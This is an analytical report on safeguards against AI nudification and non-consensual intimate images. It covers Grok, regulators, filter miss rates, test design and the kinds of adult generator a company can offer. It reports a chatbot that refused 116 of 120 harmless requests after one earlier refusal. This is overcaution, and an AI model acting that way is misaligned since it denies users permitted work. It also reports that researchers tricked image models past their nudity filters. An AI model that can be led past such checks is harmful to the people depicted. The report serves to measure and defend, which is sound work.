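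Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban on nudification when it had not enforced its existing rules. The slow pace of enforcement supports her, since a regulator that takes most of a year over images anyone could see on X may be no quicker with a new law. But the ban does fill a gap. The Digital Services Act regulates platforms and, as AI Forensics points out, did not cover Grok's web and mobile apps, so the company could tighten the rules on X while the same model kept making sexual images elsewhere. Vergnolle would narrow this gap by making X assess Grok as a related system. The ban is more direct because it makes the provider responsible wherever people use the generator.

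Canada's privacy commissioner has gone further than the others by publishing final findings. According to IBTimes UK, the commissioner concluded that xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law by launching the tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset". xAI replied that it had since stopped users from altering the clothing in photographs and added checks for offending content, but the commissioner was not persuaded because the company had not shown that these measures worked.

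This finding is compatible with the researchers' view that nudification had declined. Fewer abusive pictures on X could mean that the filter stops most attempts, or that users have moved to private tools where nobody can count their pictures. xAI could use its logs to distinguish these explanations. It could also publish how many attempts its filters blocked and how many they missed in a checked sample. Until it does, outsiders have little reason to trust its claims.

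### Failures at assistants that ban adult content

Refusing all adult content makes it easier to keep real people out of sexual images, but doesn't guarantee success. When Wired tried the kinds of prompt it had found on Grok's website, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Google's Gemini evidently had a safeguard, since it rejected one request, but it eventually produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. The safeguard probably failed because such a picture can be sexual in intent without showing any nudity, so a filter that checks for bare skin would miss it. Google declined to comment.

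A more serious failure came to light in October 2026, when security researchers fairly consistently got recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nude pictures that the companies' filters would normally block, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). These researchers had to defeat existing safeguards, whereas in January anyone could get a sexualised picture of a stranger from Grok by asking. A safeguard that only a skilled attacker can beat still stops users who would give up after one try.

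OpenAI's tests found that its newer image systems showed users a forbidden picture for about 1% of sexual prompts or fewer. Those rates apply only to the prompts OpenAI chose, and an unanticipated attack can succeed much more often. Adult generators are also at risk, and they can't fall back on blocking all nudity when an attacker gets a real person's face past the other checks.

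## Measuring whether the safeguards are reliable

An inspector who wants better evidence than xAI gave Canada's privacy commissioner can ask for four numbers:

- the miss rate for forbidden requests;
- the false block rate for lawful ones;
- the chance that a user who keeps trying succeeds within a given number of attempts;
- the time the company takes to correct a failure after someone reports it.

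The European ban sets no value for any of these, so the inspector has to judge what is good enough.

### An invented service with 10 million requests a day

As an example with invented figures, suppose an adult generator receives 10 million requests a day, and 1% of them, or 100,000, seek a sexual picture of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. The generator has three filters, which check the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. They miss 10%, 20% and 20% of the forbidden requests, respectively.

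If the filters' errors are independent, the share of requests that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%, which is 400 pictures a day. But if the errors coincide, every request that the prompt filter misses also gets past the other two, and users receive 10,000 pictures a day.

The true figure probably lies in between, because some requests are hard for every filter. The middle row of the table assumes that 2% of forbidden requests always get past all three filters and that the filters' errors on the rest are independent.

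| How the errors overlap | Forbidden requests that succeed | Pictures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all beyond chance | 0.4% | 400 |
| 2% of requests get past every filter | 2.3% | About 2,270 |
| Completely | 10% | 10,000 |

Each filter's miss rate is the same in all three rows, so an inspector who sees only those rates can't tell which row applies. The company can find out by running every filter on every test request, including those an earlier filter blocked. When OpenAI did this with two checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0, the two checks' errors overlapped slightly more than chance would predict.

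The service also blocks 2% of its 9.9 million lawful requests, or 198,000 a day. It blocks between 90,000 and 99,600 forbidden ones, so about two in three blocked requests are lawful. That share depends heavily on what people ask for. If only 0.1% of requests were for a real person, 95% of the blocks would be mistakes, even with equally accurate filters.

Inspectors should also check which total a percentage is based on. If the errors are independent, the company could truthfully say that only 0.004% of all its requests produced a forbidden picture. That figure would fall if more people asked for pictures of invented adults, even if the danger to real people stayed the same.

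### Users who keep trying

If each forbidden request succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of success at r = 0.4% | At r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 65% |
| 50 | 18% | 99.5% |
| 173 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

At 20 seconds per attempt, 173 attempts take a little under an hour. A filter that stops 99.6% of forbidden requests gives little protection against someone willing to spend an evening on it, unless the company limits how often they can try. If the company closes an account at the third blocked request, the user has a 1.2% chance of getting a forbidden picture first. They may open another account, so the limit works better if each new account requires a payment card or a fresh age check.

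A strict limit would also affect innocent users. At a false block rate of 2%, someone who makes only lawful requests reaches a third block after an average of 150 requests. A moderator should review the blocked requests before the company permanently closes an account.

Real attempts are rarely independent. *The Violation State* (2026) describes an image-generating chatbot that, after refusing one request, refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests in the same conversation, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 harmless requests in conversations without an earlier refusal. A tester who sends many forbidden requests in one conversation may therefore be measuring the after-effects of the first refusal, which would make the filters look better than they are.

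It's safer to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. The tester can make 20 separate attempts for each person in the test set, each in a new conversation, and report the number of people for whom at least one attempt succeeded.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the company tests 3,000 forbidden requests and none gets through. If the safeguards actually missed 0.1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The test therefore supports a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is three divided by the number of requests tested.

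At the invented service, a miss rate of 0.1% would still let through 100 pictures a day. Showing that fewer than one a day gets through would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, more than most companies could manage with volunteers.

Requiring a perfect score also fails many good filters. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. A test of 17,000 requests that allows up to ten failures supports the same claim, and the same filter would pass it about 75% of the time.

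The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If 30 volunteers each supply photographs for 100 requests, the company has 3,000 results from only 30 people. A filter that fails on a certain type of face might fail on all 100 requests for one volunteer and on none for the others. If the filter passes every test, the company can be 95% confident only that it fails for fewer than about one person in ten. For the same reason, a company that wants to show that its filters protect women with darker skin needs enough such women in the test, however many people take part overall.

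An inspector also can't learn much from a clean test about how a model handles requests unlike those in the test. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The models refused most requests that used the ordinary word, but all but one never refused when the request used a rare expression for the same thing. A developer who didn't think of that expression would have had no way to discover the gap.

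Inspectors can make it harder for the company to tune its filters to the test by keeping part of the test set secret and replacing it regularly. They should also add requests that have gotten past the filters in real use.

### Published failure rates

The most relevant company figures are OpenAI's for ChatGPT Images 2.5. OpenAI tested it with a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images and had software label the results. OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors and that the prompts are not typical of what users send.

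*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 pictures with nine photo-editing instructions each. The pictures covered 11 subjects, including violence, hate and sex. Some instructions were harmless, such as adjusting the brightness or blurring private details, while others asked for something harmful.

| System | Forbidden requests tested | Share that got through | Harmless requests blocked |
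|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, two versions | Sexual prompts | 0.52% and 1.04% | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Sexual prompts | 2.07% | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Harmful edits on 11 subjects | 12.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | The same | 18.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen's hosted editor | The same | 92.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen's open-weight editor, run locally | The same | 100% | 0% |

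The gap between 1% and 18% doesn't show how much OpenAI has improved. OpenAI counted a failure only if the user would have seen a forbidden picture, while Yang and colleagues counted one whenever the system returned a picture, even a harmless one. Yang and colleagues also tested an older and smaller OpenAI model.

OpenAI reports its own figures to two decimal places, but they are less precise than that. The best version's rate probably comes from one failure in 193 prompts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4% at 95% confidence.

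The wording of a test can change its result a great deal. GPT Image 1 Mini refused every request that used one harmful instruction but allowed 33% of those that used another, although a moderation program had given both the same score. The choice of pictures also matters. The same model allowed 31.5% of harmful edits to ordinary photographs unconnected with the 11 subjects, compared with 18.4% in the main test. That is worrying because nudification usually starts with an ordinary photograph. Using these photographs also cut the model's false block rate to 0.7%, so a company could make its false block rate look better by testing on bland pictures.

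None of these tests measured how often a service that allows nudity produces a sexual picture of a real person without their consent. OpenAI puts compromising depictions of real people in an "Other" category with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. Between 1.5% and 2.1% of the prompts in that category succeeded. Yang and colleagues count a system's refusal to brighten an explicit picture as a success, but an adult generator should often allow that edit.

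Much of the safety of general-purpose models also comes from refusals. In *UniSAFE* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmless results more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because one of its safeguards refused the request. None of the open-source models in the study showed signs of a working safety filter. A company that relaxes a model's refusals to allow adult content therefore has to measure its own failure rate.

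### Building a test set lawfully

Testers need to send requests that the service should refuse, but they must not create NCII. The best solution is to recruit adult volunteers who agree in writing to the test but don't enrol with the service. The service then has no more evidence of their consent than of a stranger's, so it should refuse. Reuters reporters took much the same approach when they tested Grok on photographs of themselves and one another.

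The agreement should say what kinds of pictures the test may produce, who will see them and when the company will delete them. Volunteers should be free to withdraw. A company shouldn't collect nude pictures from the web to save effort. Ding and colleagues note that some deepfake research has used nude images without consent, which repeats the harm the research is meant to prevent.

The company can run many of these tests without generating a picture. It can record whether the prompt and upload filters refuse a request, then stop the process before the model generates anything. Only testing the filter that checks finished pictures requires explicit ones.

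A company can add volunteers' names and faces to its lists of protected people and then test whether the filters detect them. This tests the matching software without using the likenesses of film stars, who are unlikely to volunteer. It doesn't show whether the list is complete or how well the model can depict famous people using what it learned in training.

Testing with AI-generated images of people is easier than recruiting real ones. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test of ten nudification sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image. None of the sites rejected the image because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. According to *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the Guardian also used simulated portraits to test general-purpose chatbots.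 Several removed religious head coverings but refused some requests to remove dresses. Whether removing a head covering counts as a failure depends on what the tester has decided to forbid, so a company should write that down before testing.

Such tests can be useful even when they are small. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that after AI Forensics tested nine editing tools on Hugging Face, France's high commissioner for children took the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

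If a site that sells nudification is tested with a picture of a synthetic person, its operator can reply that undressing an invented woman is lawful and that the site would have refused a real one. That is hard to believe, but the test can't refute it. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how these sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with real photographs that people donate. Tests with donated photographs would also show whether mainstream generators refuse to undress real people.

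Some evidence suggests that synthetic pictures are a fair substitute. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT and the local Qwen model allowed edits of AI-generated and human-made pictures at rates within two percentage points of each other. The result wouldn't apply to a service that deliberately treats the two kinds of picture differently, for example by letting users edit only characters its own system generated.

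Lawful requests need a test set too. It should include invented adults of many builds and backgrounds, enrolled performers asking for scenes they have agreed to, and prompts that mention a common name innocently. Testers should specify the sex of each figure, because neutral prompts can test two systems on largely different pictures. When Leng and colleagues sent gender-neutral sexual prompts to several models, 80% of the figures one model drew were women, compared with 18% for another.

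Tests of apparent age have to rely on clothed portraits and harmless substitutes.

### Finding failures after release

Once the service is open, moderators can check a random sample of the pictures it delivers. This worked well when an outside group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, studied Grok, because most of the pictures it sampled were sexualised.

Random sampling is much less effective when failures are rare. The invented service delivers about 9.7 million pictures a day. A random sample of 20,000 would contain fewer than one forbidden picture on average if 400 of the day's pictures were forbidden, and about 20 if 10,000 were. Random sampling would therefore detect a very large failure but wouldn't measure ordinary failures well. The company should sample more heavily where failures are likely, such as requests with an uploaded photograph and accounts with several blocks. Moderators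 also need to see the prompt and the upload, not just the finished picture.

Monitoring accounts can reveal patterns that a filter checking one request at a time misses. To catch biological misuse, OpenAI reviews conversations with both software and human reviewers, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. An adult generator could do the same with users who repeatedly ask for adult content depicting real people. Human review means that strangers may read a user's sexual fantasies, which is a good reason to limit it to accounts that the software has flagged.

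Companies can also warn each other. Through Lantern, a programme for sharing signals about child sexual exploitation, members took more than 350,000 actions against accounts, web addresses and content, according to Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026). A similar exchange for NCII would help when a banned user moves to another generator, though a user banned by mistake could then lose access to other generators too.

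### Reports from the people depicted

People are the best judges of whether a picture shows them, but they can only report pictures they know about. If a user keeps a fake nude to himself, the person it shows will never know to report it. A drop in reports is therefore weak evidence that the filters have improved.

Rising numbers are also ambiguous. British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In 2025, analysts confirmed that 221 reports involving suspected fakes met the legal threshold for CSAM, and they confirmed 268 in the first half of 2026, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The increase may mean that more children are victims or that more of them know about the service. The figures also include fakes that people made without AI.

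*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) compared the process for reporting images on seven large platforms and found it burdensome and unclear. Most of the platforms left a reported image visible while they reviewed it. US law doesn't require platforms to publish figures on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, like the US, now requires such images to be removed within 48 hours, but the European Union has no fixed deadline. It also criticizes the EU for relying on victims to find the images. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites and found manipulated sexual images of eight members of the European Parliament, all women.

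A generator's maker should measure both how long after a report it removes the picture and how long after the report it stops the service from producing more like it. Suppose a new trick raises the hypothetical service's miss rate from 0.4% to 5%, so that users receive 4,600 extra pictures a day. If the company takes three days to correct the fault, the extra pictures outnumber those that get through in a normal month. An average correction time can hide one very slow case, so an inspector should also ask for the longest one.

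After each confirmed report, the company should search its storage for other pictures of the same person and add the type of request that got past the safeguards to its test set. It can also offer to add the person's face to its gallery, but it shouldn't make this a condition of removing a picture.

### Shared fingerprints of known images

StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, helps adults stop intimate images of themselves from spreading to other sites. The user computes a fingerprint of the image, called a hash, on her own phone or computer. The image never leaves her device, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. Participating platforms compare uploads with the shared hashes and can block a match that breaks their rules.

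The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the service covered two million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and had supported more than 785,000 cases. Two million images is impressive for a system that depends on victims coming forward, but Grok published roughly as many sexualised images of women in a week and a half.

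Adult companies can take part, and Free Speech Coalition's *Integrating StopNCII.org Into Your Platform* is a guide for them. An adult generator could use the list to reject a known intimate image that someone uploads for editing, and to keep such images out of its public gallery. But the list does little to stop nudification, because the user normally starts with a clothed photograph that nobody has listed, and the result is a new image with a new hash. Some hashes still match after a picture is resized or compressed, but none will match a different picture of the same woman. She also needs a copy of a fake to compute its hash, and sites that don't take part can still show it.

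For CSAM, specialist organisations compile the lists, so a child doesn't have to find every image. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that new Ofcom rules require more sites, including pornography services, to check for known CSAM. These lists help screen uploads and training data, but they too can't match an image that a generator has just made.

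Companies also hash videos in different formats, and a hash in one format can't be converted to another. Two child-protection organisations, NCMEC and Thorn, had to reprocess more than 220,000 known abuse videos to produce hashes that Google's and Meta's systems could use, according to Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. The maker of a video generator should check which formats the main hash lists use before choosing its own.

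## Choosing what kind of adult generator to offer

A company's choice of how much adult content to sell settles a good part of the safety problem before anyone builds a filter. Six products cover most of the range. They differ mainly in how they treat the four ways a real person can end up in a sexual image: a name in the prompt, an uploaded photograph, an add-on model, and accidental resemblance.

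### Six products

A generator that refuses all sexual content closes all four routes to the extent that its refusals work. It doesn't have to determine whether the woman in a picture is real, because it should refuse to undress her either way. The remaining risk is that filters fail, as they did in October 2026, when security researchers got nude pictures from recent OpenAI and Google models. Lawful users lose all sexual content, including erotic fiction, and a crude filter also blocks life drawing.

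A company can instead allow sexual text but keep refusing sexual images. OpenAI planned this for ChatGPT, and a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget. For images, this is as safe as a full ban, but a user can still ask for an explicit story about a named person.

The third product draws invented adults and accepts neither photographs of people nor add-on models from users, so neither can be used to bring in a real person's likeness. A name check and the removal of famous people from the model make it harder, but not impossible, to generate someone by name. An image may still resemble a real person by accident, which is less harmful than a deliberate likeness because nobody targeted that person. The restrictions also prevent performers from using their own faces and couples from making pictures of themselves.

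A service for verified, consenting people allows only pictures that match the face of someone who has enrolled. All four routes are therefore nearly closed for anyone who hasn't enrolled, except twins and close lookalikes of people who have. The worst remaining error is relying on consent that somebody forced or that a former partner is exploiting. Users can't create invented characters, and performers have to trust the company with proof of who they are.

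With open uploads, the company accepts photographs of anyone and relies on filters to stop abusive edits. Lawful users lose only the requests that the filters wrongly block. But this leaves all four routes open, and the filters have no reliable way to detect whether a stranger in a holiday photograph consented to the edit.

Downloadable weights give lawful users the most freedom and privacy. Users can work without an age check, and nobody else sees their prompts. But the maker can't block a request, close an account or correct a fault in copies that people already have.

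| Product | Routes it closes | Main error that remains | What lawful users lose | Companies near it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual content | All four, if refusals hold | Filter failures | All adult content | OpenAI, Google, Midjourney |
| Sexual text only | All four for images | Sexual text about real people | Explicit images, audio and video | OpenAI's shelved adult mode |
| Invented adults, no photographs | Uploads, and add-ons if the company refuses them | Lookalikes and missed names | Pictures of themselves | None of those discussed here |
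| Verified, consenting people | Nearly all, for anyone not enrolled | Forced consent, misuse of an account | Invented characters, some privacy | Clona, for chats |
| Open uploads with filters | None | Misses on every route | Requests blocked by mistake | xAI |
| Downloadable weights | None | Any misuse after download | Almost nothing | Stability AI, despite its rules |

The third and fourth products combine well. A company can offer invented adults to everyone and a separate, verified track for performers. This allows most of what each product rules out on its own, but it costs more to run because the company needs both a good name check and an enrolment procedure.

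### Where companies stand in late 2026

OpenAI offers something close to the strictest product, although its rules leave room for more adult content. The *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, rules out erotica in text, audio and images unless a context such as science, news or art makes it appropriate. The only sexual content it forbids in every circumstance is content involving minors. OpenAI wrote that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one, with a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. The company revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version practically similar to the old one.

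The rules for users are looser than the rules for the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no general ban on sexual content for adults. They forbid "non-consensual intimate content", the sexualisation of children, and exposing minors to sexual material. The gap annoys some customers, one of whom posted a complaint titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* on the company's forum.

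OpenAI shelved its adult mode indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives several reasons besides errors in the age check. Advisers feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and some staff thought the project didn't fit the company's mission. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineering was also a problem, because models trained on data that included sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Any company that starts from a model trained to avoid sex should expect similar trouble. In September, the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

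xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, is the clearest example of open uploads with filters. In its acceptable use policy of 14 August, SpaceXSI (2026) does not forbid sexual content as such. It does forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", putting a real person's likeness in a sexual context, and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". The policy mentions no exception for consent. A performer who wants nude pictures of herself therefore seems to break it, although these bans come under a heading about infringing a person's privacy or publicity rights, and she can hardly infringe her own.

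The company's stated reason is to maximise users' control, and Elon Musk has compared the permitted nudity to that in an R-rated film. Grok's traffic suggests a commercial reason as well. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual and other "NSFW" uses make up "well over half" of that traffic. According to IBTimes UK, SpaceX has told potential investors that Grok's permissive modes bring "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery.

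In November, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the sexualised images (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Building a mode to produce nudity would not in itself break the European ban, which covers minors and real people who haven't consented. xAI would find it harder to explain why, if it wanted nudity of invented adults, it also let the same system edit photographs of strangers.

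Google's December 2024 policy forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification, though it may make exceptions for education, science, documentary and art. Midjourney, an image-generation company, has long required pictures to be safe for work so that its service stays welcoming to a broad range of people. Both companies belong in the first row of the table, but their rules don't show how often they succeed in preventing what they forbid. Gemini, for example, produced a picture of a celebrity in a giant's hand despite Google's policy.

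Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, is harder to classify. In July 2025, it banned sexually explicit uses of its models, so its written policy resembles Google's. But anyone can download several of those models and run them where the company can't see how they are used. The ban gives Stability AI grounds to act against a business that openly breaks it, but does little to stop someone using a model privately. Civitai, which distributes altered versions of such models, allows adult content but no longer allows models of real people.

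Clona, which the adult performer Riley Reid launched in 2023, sells conversations with AI versions of performers who have agreed to take part. Reid started it because she thought AI would enter the industry anyway and performers were better off with a share in it. Clona is a small service built around chat, so it hasn't had to work out how to check thousands of explicit pictures. But it shows a company can start with performers who want a replica and build the product around them.

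### Sexual text about real people

If an employee asks a chatbot for an explicit story about a named colleague and posts it in the office chat, safeguards for faces and photographs don't help because there is no picture. Most of the new laws don't apply either. The Minnesota act, the US Take It Down Act and the British offence of creating intimate images all concern images. The European ban also covers audio "or similar material", but a written story is probably too different from a realistic recording to count. The colleague would have to rely on older laws against harassment or defamation, or on her employer.

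Explicit text about a real person is usually less harmful than a realistic picture, because readers know that someone made the story up. Text generators also add less to what an abuser can do, since anyone could already write a crude paragraph about a colleague, whereas a convincing fake nude used to take skill. But fake explicit messages, written in the colleague's style and with true details about her life, could persuade a partner or an employer that she sent them.

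The companies' rules cover part of this. OpenAI forbids harassment and defamation, and its ban on non-consensual intimate content is not limited to pictures. SpaceXSI forbids depictions of a person that are defamatory or that place them in a "false light", an American legal term for a misleading and offensive portrayal. It isn't clear that either company's rules forbid an explicit story about a neighbour that the user keeps to himself, or a chatbot that plays his former girlfriend. Even if nobody else ever sees them, a long sexual conversation with the chatbot could feed a fixation on the real woman.

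Text is easier to screen than images in one respect, because the name, workplace and shared history that make someone identifiable are often in the conversation, where a language model can read them. An adult text mode could refuse sexual scenes about anyone with a full name and use the rest of the conversation to judge less obvious cases. Fans who write erotic stories about film stars would object, and some of their stories are lawful and harmless, but they could still write them without this tool. Screening also can't stop a user from adding a name to a finished story, just as it can't stop him from captioning a picture.

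Text products have another problem that better name checks won't solve. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews products for families, found that Grok's companion characters engage in explicit role play and reward continued use by unlocking special clothing. In long conversations, even companions built for teenagers began sending explicit replies to teenagers' accounts. A company shouldn't choose text over other formats on the assumption that it is safe.

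### The case for allowing adult content

The argument for adult content starts from the claim that adults may make and see lawful sexual material, and that a software company should not decide otherwise. After critics attacked his announcement of the adult mode, OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We are not the elected moral police of the world" (as quoted by Nolan). *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that it makes little sense for a model to behave as if human sexuality went no further than the basic facts of reproduction.

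Freedom of speech restrains governments, not companies, and a company may decline to make pornography just as a bookshop may decline to stock it. The best counterargument is that there are many bookshops, while a few AI companies and payment processors can decide what most people are able to make. That is a good reason for lawmakers not to ban generators of invented adults, but it doesn't oblige any particular company to build one. It also doesn't justify open uploads, because a user can express a sexual fantasy without a photorealistic picture of someone they know.

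The next premise is that some adults have more at stake than others. Performers could earn money from licensed replicas without filming every scene. Gay, transgender and disabled people may find little commercial pornography that depicts people like them as they would choose, and a generator could make it. Broad filters also tend to treat these groups badly. When Tumblr banned adult content in 2018, its software flagged many posts that weren't adult, and LGBT users complained of losing a community.

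For performers, however, the premise supports some products and counts against others. According to Nolan, the investment firm Ark Invest estimated that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. A generator of invented women competes with real performers. It may also have been trained on their posts, since 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* points out that years of sex workers' posts ended up in training data. Performers gain from a verified service that pays them but may well lose from one that draws only invented adults, even though that product is simpler to make safe. A company that cites performers' interests should be able to show what it pays them.

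### Whether bans send people to worse tools

The last premise is that a ban sends people to services with no safeguards instead of reducing demand. For lawful users, this is at least plausible. 404 Media reports that people hold erotic conversations with Claude, Gemini and models they run themselves, whether or not the rules permit it. The market for adult AI is also growing while most large companies refuse to serve it, and The Next Web describes the companies that do as smaller and less scrutinised. But the market's growth alone doesn't show that these refusals caused it. A study that followed the same users before and after a ban would be better evidence, because it would show who switches services and what they do there.

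The evidence on whether abusive users go elsewhere when they are blocked is mixed. Many members of Reddit's deepfake forum moved to another site after the 2018 ban, but only about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted turned up on Hugging Face. According to Lawfare, requests for undressed images spiked once it became clear that Grok would make them, reaching 6,700 an hour by some researchers' estimates. Nudification apps were already available, and some of these Grok users had probably tried them, but the surge suggests that many others acted because it had become free and easy. If so, making it harder should prevent some abuse.

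A well-built adult generator gives a man who wants a nude picture of his colleague no reason to stay away from nudification sites, because it refuses his request just as a generator without adult content does. Any benefit from drawing people away from these sites has to come from lawful users, who might otherwise join a service that makes it easy to create nude images of real people, or whose money would keep that service in business.

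Leaving the money aside, allowing adult content reduces the number of forbidden images if:

D × p > A × r × u

D is the number of lawful users the new service keeps away from unsafe services in a year, and p is the average number of forbidden images each would have made there. A is the number of forbidden requests the new service receives in a year, r is its miss rate, and u is the share of the missed images that users wouldn't have made elsewhere.

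Suppose the service diverts 100,000 people, one in 20 of whom would otherwise have made a forbidden image. That prevents 5,000 images. Suppose it also receives a million forbidden requests, and half of the images it fails to block would not otherwise have been made. At a miss rate of 0.4%, it adds 2,000 images and the public is better off. At 2.3%, it adds 11,500 and the public is worse off. These figures are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of D, p or u. But a company controls A and r, and refusing photographs reduces both. The displacement argument is therefore much stronger for a service limited to invented adults than for one with open uploads, though the one with open uploads needs defending more.

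### The case against

Opponents argue that any generator able to draw nudity makes abuse easier, because the model supplies the body and an abuser needs only a real person's face. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American campaign group, objected as soon as OpenAI said it was exploring adult content, and pointed out that the company had signed child-safety principles. Those principles don't rule out adult content, but they make an adult model more expensive to build properly, because the company has to keep pictures of children out of its training data.

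Defenders can reply that nudity is dangerous only if users can add a real person's face. A service that takes no photographs or add-ons and refuses names gives an abuser almost nothing that he couldn't get from an ordinary pornography site. That is true at launch, but opponents can answer that companies loosen their rules when growth slows, and that adding uploads later takes one product decision. Two months before Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT, he said that a "sex bot avatar" would "juice growth" and that OpenAI had resisted the temptation. Outsiders can't rely on a company's restraint to last, so a regulator should treat an adult service that adds photo uploads as a new product that needs a new assessment.

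Another objection is that the benefits and harms are unfairly distributed. The company earns the subscription and the user gets the picture, while the person whom a filter fails to protect is only harmed. She never agreed to the risk and usually doesn't know about it. SpaceX warned its investors that Grok might produce non-consensual imagery, but nobody warned the women whose photographs were on X.

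Liability would help, since a company that had to compensate every victim would take more care over uploads, but compensation can cover only part of the harm. The usual reply is that society accepts other products that sometimes injure bystanders, such as cars, and makes the people responsible pay. But most people hit by a car know about it, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. A woman may never discover a fake nude that one man keeps on his phone, so she can't claim for it, and an adult generator does nothing for her. The rest of the harm has to be prevented, and the simplest way to do that is to refuse her photograph.
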